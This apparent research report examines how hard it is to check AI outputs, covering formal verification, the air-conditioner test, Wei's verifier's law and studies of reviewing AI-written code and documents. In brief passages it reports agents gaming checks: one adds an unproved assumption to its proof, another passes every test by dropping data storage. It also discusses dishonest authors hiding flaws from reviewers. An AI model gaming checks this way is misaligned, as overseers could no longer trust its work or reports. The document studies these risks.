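The 2024 discussion of Wentworth's disagreement with Christiano used the example of a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values. To put this choice in NP, somebody would have to write down a fast test that only the right refrigerator passes, and the shopper has no idea how to do that. Even a perfect simulation of the shopper wouldn't provide the test, because what people say they want and what they choose both differ from what they value in the long run. An AI could offer a formal proof that one refrigerator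 was best, and a proof assistant could check every step, but the shopper still couldn't tell whether the proof started from the right assumptions about their values.

Somebody replied that the difficulty here is conceptual. In complexity theory, a "problem" is a formal question that some computation would answer. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is probably outside NP, but anyone can describe a slow method, such as trying every assignment. Nobody can describe even a slow way to compute the best refrigerator for a person. If the shopper could write a scoring formula that was quick to compute, the task would be trivial, since they could score every model in the shop and buy the one with the highest score.

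If this reply is right, complexity theory provides no evidence on whether refrigerators are easy to judge, like a sudoku solution, or hard, like the halting problem. The shopper can still state some requirements exactly, such as a width under 60 centimetres, and check those with a tape measure.

### Four conditions, tried on a contractor's program

Suppose a dental clinic pays a contractor for a program that books appointments. For the theorems to apply, the clinic needs an exact property, such as "no dentist ever has two patients at the same time." "The receptionists find it easy to use" is too inexact to prove, so somebody would first have to replace it with something else, such as a limit on the number of clicks per booking.

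It also matters whether the claim is existential, meaning that one example proves it. One double booking proves that the program has a fault, but the clinic can't rule out double bookings by testing a few cases. The contractor can make it easy to prove that the program never double-books by storing each dentist's day as a row of time slots with room for one name in each, which leaves nowhere to record a second patient.

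When the clinic has no exact property to check, it can still run an easy, safe trial in which the receptionists use the program beside the paper diary for a week and say whether they like it. This trial won't reveal a security hole that leaks patients' records only when somebody attacks. A trial may also fail to show who was at fault. In another example from the 2024 discussion, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. When the product launches and fails, the worker who made one small connector still doesn't know whether the connector worked.

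Finally, the checker must know what to look for. The clinic may never think to ask what happens to bookings when the clocks change. A good contractor will bring this up, but a customer with only vague ideas then depends on the contractor to say what is worth asking. If the contractor is an AI, the customer depends on it to report what it knows.

The theorems strictly require only an exactly stated property. Without one, people rely on trials and experienced checkers, which offer no guarantee about what a dishonest supplier could get past them.

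### What a specification costs

A frequent objection is that writing an exact statement takes as much work as writing the program. The 2024 discussion gave the example of a customer who receives a large amount of C code and could in principle verify it formally, but would first have to say exactly what the code should do. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer than the application and much harder to write. Programmers who write code by hand usually work out a specification in their heads as they go, so someone who must write it down first has to do so without the help of coding.

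Some properties are much easier to state exactly than others. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program with a formal proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. That requirement takes one sentence, however complicated the compression method. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, but a user can rule that out by looking at the file sizes.

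It is easy to leave something out of even a small specification. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts every third item of a list, starting with the first, and leaves the rest alone. Given 9, 4, 7, 2, it should return 2, 4, 7, 9. The paper's specification requires that the output have the same items as the input, that the other items stay where they were, and that every third item be in order. Without the first requirement, a program that returned 0, 4, 7, 0 would pass. Experts needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for 164 tasks, most of them short programming exercises like this one. If "several" means four, that is about an hour per task, which is probably longer than writing the programs would take.

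An AI could write the specification too. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six models that Yang and colleagues tested, wrote specifications that passed their tests for 46 of the 164 tasks, or 28%. This understates the quality of its specifications, because passing also required the model to prove that a specification accepted a large set of correct examples, and it managed that for only 50 of the 164 specifications written by the experts. A clearer weakness is that 36 of its own specifications were not valid in the formal language.

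The results are more worrying when the AI can see a faulty program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models write formal specifications. They gave the models a requirement in plain language and a C program that was supposed to meet it, without saying whether it did. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification. Wang and colleagues could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. For between 4% and 9%, depending on the model, the faulty program passed verification, more often because the model had copied the program's error into the specification than because the specification required too little. The quarter probably underestimates what these models can do, since they ran with their reasoning mode off and many of GPT-5.5's specifications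 were too complex to classify.

One of the correct programs shows why it is tempting to copy a specification from the code. The program counts the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and gains a new layer at each step, using the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification that required this same formula. The verifier accepted it immediately, and would have done so even if the formula had been wrong. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it described how the diamond grows, which was closer to what the user had asked for, but the verifier couldn't prove that the formula matched the description.

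Models also do worse in specialised languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports a test of 30 models on TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. Only a few hundred public examples of TLA+ exist, and at best 8.6% of the models' specifications had the right meaning. Agents that can work in a real codebase do better. *Specula* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents wrote TLA+ specifications that reproduced known bugs in five real systems. But the agents had no reliable way to decide how much detail to include, and they often assumed the textbook rules for well-known protocols even where the programmers had deliberately departed from them.

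A partial specification can still reveal errors. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that AI-written conditions on what functions may return caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise some code and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the result but point out that a run like this doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. A developer can confirm a bug in the code even if the specification that revealed it was poor.

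### When proofs become cheap

Once someone supplies the specification, AIs can do much of the remaining work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that models produced programs with machine-checked proofs for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *Prediction* (2025) forecast that as proving became automatic, the hard part would become defining the specification correctly.

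A project at MIT is the best evidence so far that easy checking carries over to tasks without an exact statement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to read it because the proof assistant Rocq checks it. The researchers could also audit the specifications of individual functions less carefully, since a mismatch between specifications would block the proof of the final theorem.

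People do have to read the final theorem. Roughly, it implies that if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. It doesn't require the system to print anything, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it. Anyone can rule that out by starting xv6 and typing the command. The proof covers every possible order of events inside the machine, which no trial could. The theorem also doesn't cover whether one program can leak data to another, and no quick trial would settle that.

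Much of the human work went into deciding what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's prompts were about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents effective at proofs but poor at choosing abstractions. For the file system, the agents reasoned directly about the contents of disk blocks until the researchers made them introduce the ideas of a file and a directory. When the researchers hadn't fully understood a task, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. When one agent ran into a bug it didn't recognize, it changed the xv6 code and added an unproved assumption. The project's automatic checks list the assumptions behind the final theorem, so people can catch an added one if they read the list.

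*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar shift for security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. The largest remaining risk was that the specification might not match the published standard it was meant to express. Such standards come with test data and other people's programs that the developers could compare against, which the dental clinic lacks.

Developers can also save effort by reusing one specification. *lf-lean* describes a system for translating material from Rocq into Lean, in which people define once what counts as a correct translation and the AI can then do any number of translations. The reported speed-up over manual verification was 350-fold. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A property such as "never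 reads outside its own memory" means much the same for any program, but developers have to work out separately what each clinic wants from its booking system.

For some programs, the cost objection is therefore much weaker than it was. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports that generating specifications and verifying a program cost $0.62 and took 28 minutes on average, and mentions that doing this by hand for one real parser had taken five months. These figures are for different programs, so they don't measure the saving. They also leave out the time needed to check that the specifications match what the user meant.

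### Qualities that buyers can and cannot see

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover by using the product, such as the taste of tinned fish. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge at a reasonable cost even after use. A driver whose garage has replaced the gearbox can tell that the car runs, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

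One AI output can have all three kinds of quality. A user can see a program's layout before running it and will find out in use whether it is fast enough, but may never learn whether it contains a hidden back door. Buyers judge credence qualities by things like reputation and second opinions. If somebody can state a credence quality exactly, a formal proof can let the buyer confirm it before paying.

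### The air-conditioner test of 2022

Wentworth's example of a defect that buyers miss was the single-hose portable air conditioner. It takes in indoor air, blows cooled air back into the room and sends hot air out of the window through the hose, so outdoor air leaks in to replace what has left. Users feel the cool air from the machine and don't blame it for the warm air coming in elsewhere. A second hose, which brings in outdoor air to carry the heat away, avoids the problem. Wentworth estimated that it would add at most $20 to a machine costing $300 to $500, and concluded that manufacturers left it out because buyers didn't notice the difference. He expected people to miss fatal problems with AI for the same reason.

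Christiano thought that the single-hose design lost only 25% to 30% of an air conditioner's cooling. He cited official efficiency ratings and a comparison by Wirecutter, a product review site. Both turned out to be weak checks, because Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine, and the official ratings gave 80% of their weight to conditions only 3°F warmer outdoors than indoors, when outdoor air leaking in does little harm.

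Christiano also had a formula. Air leaving through the hose carries out heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room, and the air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to how much hotter it is outdoors. So

fraction of cooling lost = (outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside)

If it is 85°F outside and 70°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 15/60, or 25%.

In *Preregistration*, Wentworth planned to attach a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner, run it in a bedroom with and without that hose until temperatures settled, and measure how much cooler the room was than the air outdoors. He was about 90% confident that this difference would be at least 50% greater with two hoses, and his median guess was that it would double. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33% to 43%, since 1/0.75 is 1.33 and 1/0.7 is 1.43.

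*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* gives these differences between outdoor and indoor temperature:

| Setting | One hose | Two hoses | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Machine off | 13.1°F | 13.1°F | none |

(A reader's comment gives the high-fan figure for one hose as 18.3°F, but this is a copying error.)

Both men had predicted too large an effect, probably because most of what the test measured had nothing to do with the air conditioner. The last row shows that the room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the machine off. Wentworth suspected that cooler neighbouring rooms were affecting the temperature, or that the room warmed up too slowly for tests of this length. One commenter said that a building takes about a day to respond and that each test should have run longer than that.

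Wentworth then compared the indoor temperatures with the temperature when the machine was off. On this measure, with the fan on high, the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, which matches his original guess of a doubling. He warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he hadn't planned. It was also cooler outdoors when he took the machine-off measurement (82°F, against 85°F to 88°F for most of the testing), which makes the second hose look better than it was. Subtracting 13.1°F from the figures in the table instead gives an increase in cooling from the second hose of about 60% on high and 30% on low.

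Christiano said that the measurements hardly changed his best guess, although he had found two errors in his reasoning that happened to cancel out. He had overestimated the exhaust temperature, and he had missed a point about how air leaks into buildings that roughly halved the loss. After allowing for humidity, he settled on a loss of 35% to 40%, which means a second hose would give 54% to 67% more cooling.

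The test provides little evidence about how common hidden defects are. Wentworth acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the example, so even a clear success would have been weak evidence for his general view. The test also didn't measure what buyers would choose if they understood the difference. One reader had bought a single-hose machine knowing about two-hose ones. Another found that only 3 of 694 models at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses, and thought this reasonable in a country where people need air conditioning only a few days a year. Someone else replied that a smaller two-hose machine might give those buyers more cooling for their money.

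The episode is better evidence about checking. The trial was inexpensive and safe, and it measured an exact quantity that two capable people had made predictions about. But that quantity depended mostly on the building. Wentworth took this as further support for his view that the measure people choose will fail to capture what they care about, especially on the first try. Christiano observed that he had missed a consideration that takes very little expertise to understand once somebody raises it, and he related this to his view that checking is easier than generation.

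### Wei's account of tasks that are easy to check

In 2025 Wei argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, an AI makes many attempts and learns from the reward that a check gives each one. Wei predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check, and called this the "verifier's law". A task is easy to check in this sense if people agree on what a good solution is, and if the check takes seconds, can run on many solutions at once, closely tracks the quality of a solution, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Google's AlphaEvolve makes progress on problems like this by proposing many solutions and keeping the ones that score well.

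If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest at the tasks where users have least need to trust it. Progress in formal proof between 2025 and 2026 fits this prediction. Wei's evidence is less helpful, because it consists largely of benchmarks that AI has solved. As Wei says, tests that are hard to mark seldom become popular benchmarks, so the record has few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones.

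A more serious problem is that an easy check may measure the wrong thing. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Lorica reports that a coding agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the result passed every test. Training an AI on such a check would reward it for finding more shortcuts like this.

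Tasks that are hard to check as a whole may have parts that are easy to check. *rethinking verifiability* suggests that an agent could devise its own checks for subproblems while it works. This could extend Wei's prediction to larger projects, though somebody would still have to judge whether the parts together give the user what they wanted. Cunningham expects machine checking to spread well beyond code and proofs. He predicts that people will publish documents with a checklist showing whether Claude, Gemini and GPT each rate the text as accurate, consistent, original and readable. None of those properties has an exact statement, so a tick would be another AI's opinion, and readers would need some reason to rely on it.

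## People checking AI-written code: cost and accuracy, 2022 to 2026

Software is a good place to measure how well people check AI outputs, because AI writes a lot of it and many projects keep public records of every change. A developer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. If the reviewers approve, somebody merges it into the main version. In open-source projects, the maintainers, who look after the program, decide whether to merge it. Developers also run automated tests, which check that the program gives the right results for certain inputs.

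### Changes that pass the tests

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written changes. The changes were attempts to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in real projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 changes by people. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

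METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and puts the gap between the two checks at 24 percentage points. That figure includes an adjustment. The projects had really merged all 47 human changes in the past, but the maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Without this adjustment the gap is 35 points. Together the two gaps imply roughly these averages, as a share of all the problems the models attempted:

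| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adjustment | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| After adjustment | 58% | 34% | 24 points |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. They objected to some changes on style, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions, but they also rejected changes that broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the reported problem. Passing the tests therefore did not reliably show even that the program worked. Valid fixes seldom failed the tests, however. The maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of them.

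These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. As METR points out, each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The models are also old by the standards of December 2026.

The 68% shows how much reviewers can disagree about the same code. Some of the disagreement may come from the study's setup, since the maintainers judged old problems without the automatic checks they normally run. They also rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that they often objected to details. "Acceptable to a maintainer" has no exact definition, so when two maintainers disagree, nobody can say which one is wrong.

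METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Comparing the two times would show directly how much faster checking was than writing, but METR's report gives neither figure.

In an earlier exercise, METR's researchers (2025) reviewed 15 changes that an AI agent had made on much larger tasks, and found none that they could merge as it stood. For each change that passed the tests, they estimated how long a person would need to make it acceptable. The average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15.

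### How many flaws reviewers find

Researchers can measure how many flaws reviewers miss by planting some. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) put 48 flaws into 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Some were bugs, such as a function that used base 8 instead of base 16. Most, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program, only made the code harder to maintain. Twenty-nine professional developers then reviewed the programs, sometimes with help from an AI.

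Without help, the developers found a median of half the planted flaws in a program and took 42 minutes on average. The programs were small and needed no specialist knowledge, and the developers could run them. If a program has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a reviewer who would find half of all such flaws reports nothing, the chance falls only to about 33%. It would fall to 9% if the critic in the earlier example, which would report 90% of such flaws, reported nothing.

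The programs in this experiment were not AI-written, and reviewers may treat AI code differently. To test this, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the work of an AI tool, showing the label on each part to only some participants.

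Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts. But their eye movements were no more detailed, and 20 of the 32 said the label hadn't changed how they judged the code. Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra time helped participants find more flaws.

Reviewing real AI-written changes also seems to take somewhat more work. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that AI code has more problems, that reviewers are more suspicious of it, or that asking an AI for another revision takes less effort than asking a colleague.

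### Whether checking uses up the time saved

If checking and repairing AI code took longer than writing the code themselves, developers would be slower with AI than without it. METR found such a slowdown in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

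That result is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

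METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

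These trials timed the whole task, including writing instructions, waiting, checking and repairing. If a developer finishes sooner with AI and checks the code to the same standard as before, these steps together must take less time than writing the code by hand. But a developer could also save time by checking less. Some of METR's participants said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, so the times alone don't show whether careful checking takes little time.

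### From more code to more releases

In a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared how much code developers write with how much software they release. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier who never adopted it, then compared how their activity changed. The figures below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits whole files under the developer's supervision. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

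| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines but released only a fifth more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which code passes through a series of stages. At each stage, people have to combine the previous stage's output with their own effort. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. If it is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road.

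Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for effort at the later stages. Suppose the amount of code is multiplied by *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. With this elasticity, the output of that stage is multiplied by

1 / ∛(*w*/*A*³ + 1 − *w*)

where *w* is the weight of code in that stage's output. A weight of 1/2 means that 1% more code raises output by about 0.5%. If *A* is 2, for example, the sum under the root is 1/16 + 1/2, or 0.5625. Its cube root is about 0.826, so output is multiplied by 1.21. As *A* grows without limit, the first term disappears and output is multiplied by 1/∛0.5, which is about 1.26. However much code AI writes, output at that stage can't rise by more than about 26%.

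Equal weights make the calculation simple, but the weight that fits the data best is 0.75, which gives a higher limit:

| Amount of code | Output with *w* = 0.5 | Output with *w* = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubled | +21% | +43% |
| 8.4 times as much, as with interactive agents | +26% | +58% |
| Unlimited | +26% | +59% |

Those limits are for one stage. In the model, code passes through five such stages before release, and each later stage reduces the gain again. With a weight of 0.75 and unchanged human effort at every stage, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. This is close to the 10% for autocomplete because Demirer and colleagues chose the parameters to fit the autocomplete figures. They suggest that interactive agents do better because the agents also help at some later stages, for example by summarising changes for the person who handles them.

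The 0.25 figure reflects more than how hard it is to check code. Human effort in the model includes review, but also fitting changes together, coordinating with colleagues, making design decisions and preparing a release. Developers may also have no reason to release more often. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the major app stores but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

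The data have other limits. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines but not the number of releases. People may also adopt new tools just before a busy period. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool that doesn't use AI, and found that their commits rose by about 23%. That is far less than the 109% for interactive agents, but it suggests some of the measured effect could come from timing.

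### What AI reviewers add

If human review is one of the limits on software development, AI might do part of the reviewing. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when an AI had written criticisms for them. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. For errors that ChatGPT had made in normal use, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and found about as many real bugs.

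Tufano and colleagues had less encouraging results that year. In some reviews, developers started from a review written by GPT-4, which had identified 42% of the planted flaws on average. These developers found a median of half the flaws, the same as without help, because they mostly looked at the code GPT-4 had flagged. They took an average of 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 42 without it, although the difference was not statistically significant.

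In a third version, Tufano and colleagues gave the developers a list of every planted flaw and said an AI had written the list. The developers kept nearly all of these flaws in their final reviews, about twice the share they found alone. They averaged 57 minutes, again not significantly different from working alone. This supports the argument that people can use an AI's reports of flaws they would not have found themselves. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether people can recognise a false alarm, because every flaw on the list was real.

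*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a firm that introduced an AI reviewer. The number of human comments on each pull request did not fall significantly, and the firm saw no clear time savings, but most of its developers thought the tool improved the code.

AI reviewers have since become much better at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 old changes to open-source programs, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. They asked AI models to review the changes without telling them anything was wrong. The best model released by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, named the known bug in its first five comments 47.7% of the time. By July, Claude Opus 5 did so 71.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2.97 and in about ten minutes.

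Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and the best AI together would catch 82.1%. Half of the 1,000 bugs came from comments that human reviewers had made before the change was merged, and the other half had got past reviewers, so the 50% does not measure human skill. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which is 32.1% of all the bugs and brings the combined total to 82.1%. The 64.2% is more informative because it shows that an AI can find many bugs that human reviewers let through.

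The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reviewer couldn't see from the changed lines alone. In two private repositories (collections of code) belonging to a large company, only 23% of the bugs were visible from those lines alone, compared with 46% in the public repositories, and the models' performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues also noticed that the models sometimes relied on misleading comments in the code or misleading descriptions of the change. Nobody had written these to fool an AI reviewer, but a dishonest author might be able to exploit the same weakness.

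### False alarms and wrong approvals

An AI reviewer can catch more bugs by making more comments, but someone still has to decide which comments are right. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and a review counted as a success if any of the first five named the known bug. A different test would require the reviewer to accept or reject each change, then count both the buggy changes it accepted and the correct ones it rejected.

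In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026) had three Claude models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the ordinary SWE-bench tests, but the researchers used stricter tests and their own checks to class 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, and could read the code and run its own tests.

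| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | $0.02 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

At medium effort, Haiku rejected 20% of the correct changes, the highest false-alarm rate in the study. Even the best reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong changes. Two of the three researchers belong to a project that makes an AI code review tool, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate these failures.

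The benefit of such a reviewer depends on how many changes are wrong to begin with. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 167 in every 1,000 Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of these, along with 48 of the 833 correct ones. The share of correct changes would rise from 83.3% before review to 91.2% among those accepted. The review would cost about 12 cents a change.

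The true error rate may be lower, because some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may have been correct approvals. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, an AI judged that the original problem report did not require what the stricter test checked. It judged that the report clearly required it in only 6 cases. Shen and colleagues also changed 11 of the 90 classifications when they rechecked them all after the experiment. It is hard to measure how well a checker works without an exact specification, because people first have to agree on which outputs are good.

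Opus had presumably seen the official fixes used in the experiment during training. Given only the text of the problem report, it could reproduce 67% of the lines in those fixes that did not appear in the report. When its review seemed to rely on this memory, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% otherwise. Those changes might have been harder to judge, but a reviewer that remembers a good solution may also examine the proposed change less carefully.

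False alarms can lead to needless code edits even if no person reads them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a test in which GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, commented on pull requests and one of two AI coding agents then responded. Each agent edited the code in 12 of 15 runs on pull requests without defects. On pull requests with defects, Copilot's comments did not significantly change how often the agents repaired them.

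*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. Developers may have had good reasons for ignoring many of the other AI suggestions, and a suggestion can be correct without being worth the trouble. But someone still had to read all of them to find the ones worth adopting.

### Changes that people do not review

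Much AI-written code goes unchecked even though somebody could have checked it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found many AI-written pull requests receive no review. Among those that do, AI reviewers do a substantial part of the work, and the people involved are often steering the AI that wrote the code instead of reviewing it independently.

So far, AI-written code does not seem to have caused a large increase in bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bugs to the changes that introduced them and reports that merged changes by AI agents were generally no more likely to have introduced a bug than merged changes by people. The rate for agents reportedly fell between the second and third quarters of the projects' development. The comparison excludes changes that maintainers rejected, so it describes AI code after whatever checking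 took place. It also misses bugs that nobody has found yet, including any back door that a dishonest author hid well.

Engineers at the AI laboratories themselves are each producing more code. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer working without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of contributors' working days, one person's merged changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. The estimates don't cover review, but they give an idea of how much work reviewers face. If reviewing a change takes a tenth as long as writing it without AI, reviewing one such day's work would take more than 2.4 hours, and three engineers working at that rate would fill a reviewer's whole day.

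Developers can reduce the load by reviewing some changes less closely than others. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, recommend giving complex changes more human and AI attention, and telling AI reviewers about the project and its priorities. Selective review saves time only if somebody can tell in advance which changes need the attention. Size is a useful guide for honest mistakes, since the AI reviewers missed more bugs in larger changes, but a poor guide to sabotage, because an author who wanted to avoid close review could put the flaw in a small change.

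## People checking AI-written documents: cost and accuracy, 2023 to 2026

A developer can run a program to see what it does, but a reader has to check a report claim by claim. Some claims take a minute or two to check, some take hours, and some can't be settled by the time the reader needs to decide.

### The time it takes to check a report

Suppose an AI writes a ten-page report on whether a town should build a tram line. It cites 40 sources, quotes from 10 of them, contains 5 calculations, summarises 2 long documents and makes 3 forecasts. The checking times below are assumptions for a reader who knows the subject and can open every source.

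| What the reader checks | Items | Minutes each | Total minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cited source exists | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| The quoted words are in the source | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| The source supports the statement it is cited for | 40 | 15 | 600 |
| The calculation is right | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| The summary is fair to the whole document | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| The forecast is right | 3 | no amount is enough | |

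Checking everything except the forecasts takes 940 minutes (15 hours 40 minutes). If the reader would have needed 40 hours to research and write the report, using the AI and doing all this checking still saves about 24 hours. Almost two-thirds of the checking time is spent reading sources to see whether they support the report. Confirming the sources and quotations are real takes only 110 minutes, about 12% of the total.

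If the report forecasts 20,000 passengers a day in 2040, the reader can examine the reasoning but can't confirm the number until 2040. Omissions are also hard to check. If the report leaves out a study of a similar line that lost money, none of its 40 citations will lead the reader to that study, so the reader has to search for whatever might be missing and decide when to stop.

A reader in a hurry might look up 10 of the 40 sources, chosen at random. If four are invented, the reader has about a 70% chance of finding at least one, and finding one is a good reason to check the rest. If only one is invented, the chance of finding it is 25%.

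The AI can speed up the slowest step by quoting the exact passage that supports each statement. If this cuts the time per citation from 15 minutes to 3, the full check takes 7 hours and 40 minutes. The quoted passage works much like a certificate in mathematics, but it is less reliable because a genuine passage can mislead when taken out of context.

The effort needed to check legal documents varies in a similar way. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists four kinds of AI mistake and what catches each one. A free lookup tool catches a case that doesn't exist, and software from the nonprofit Free Law Project can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record. Someone has to read a real case carefully to catch that it doesn't support the lawyer's point. To catch a case that a later court has overturned, the lawyer needs a citator,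 a service that tracks how later decisions have treated earlier ones. The fourth mistake is a weak argument, such as conceding a point the client didn't need to give up, and catching it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

### Invented sources

The quickest check would have caught many of the best-documented failures. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. At two minutes per case, a lawyer could look up 30 cases in an hour.

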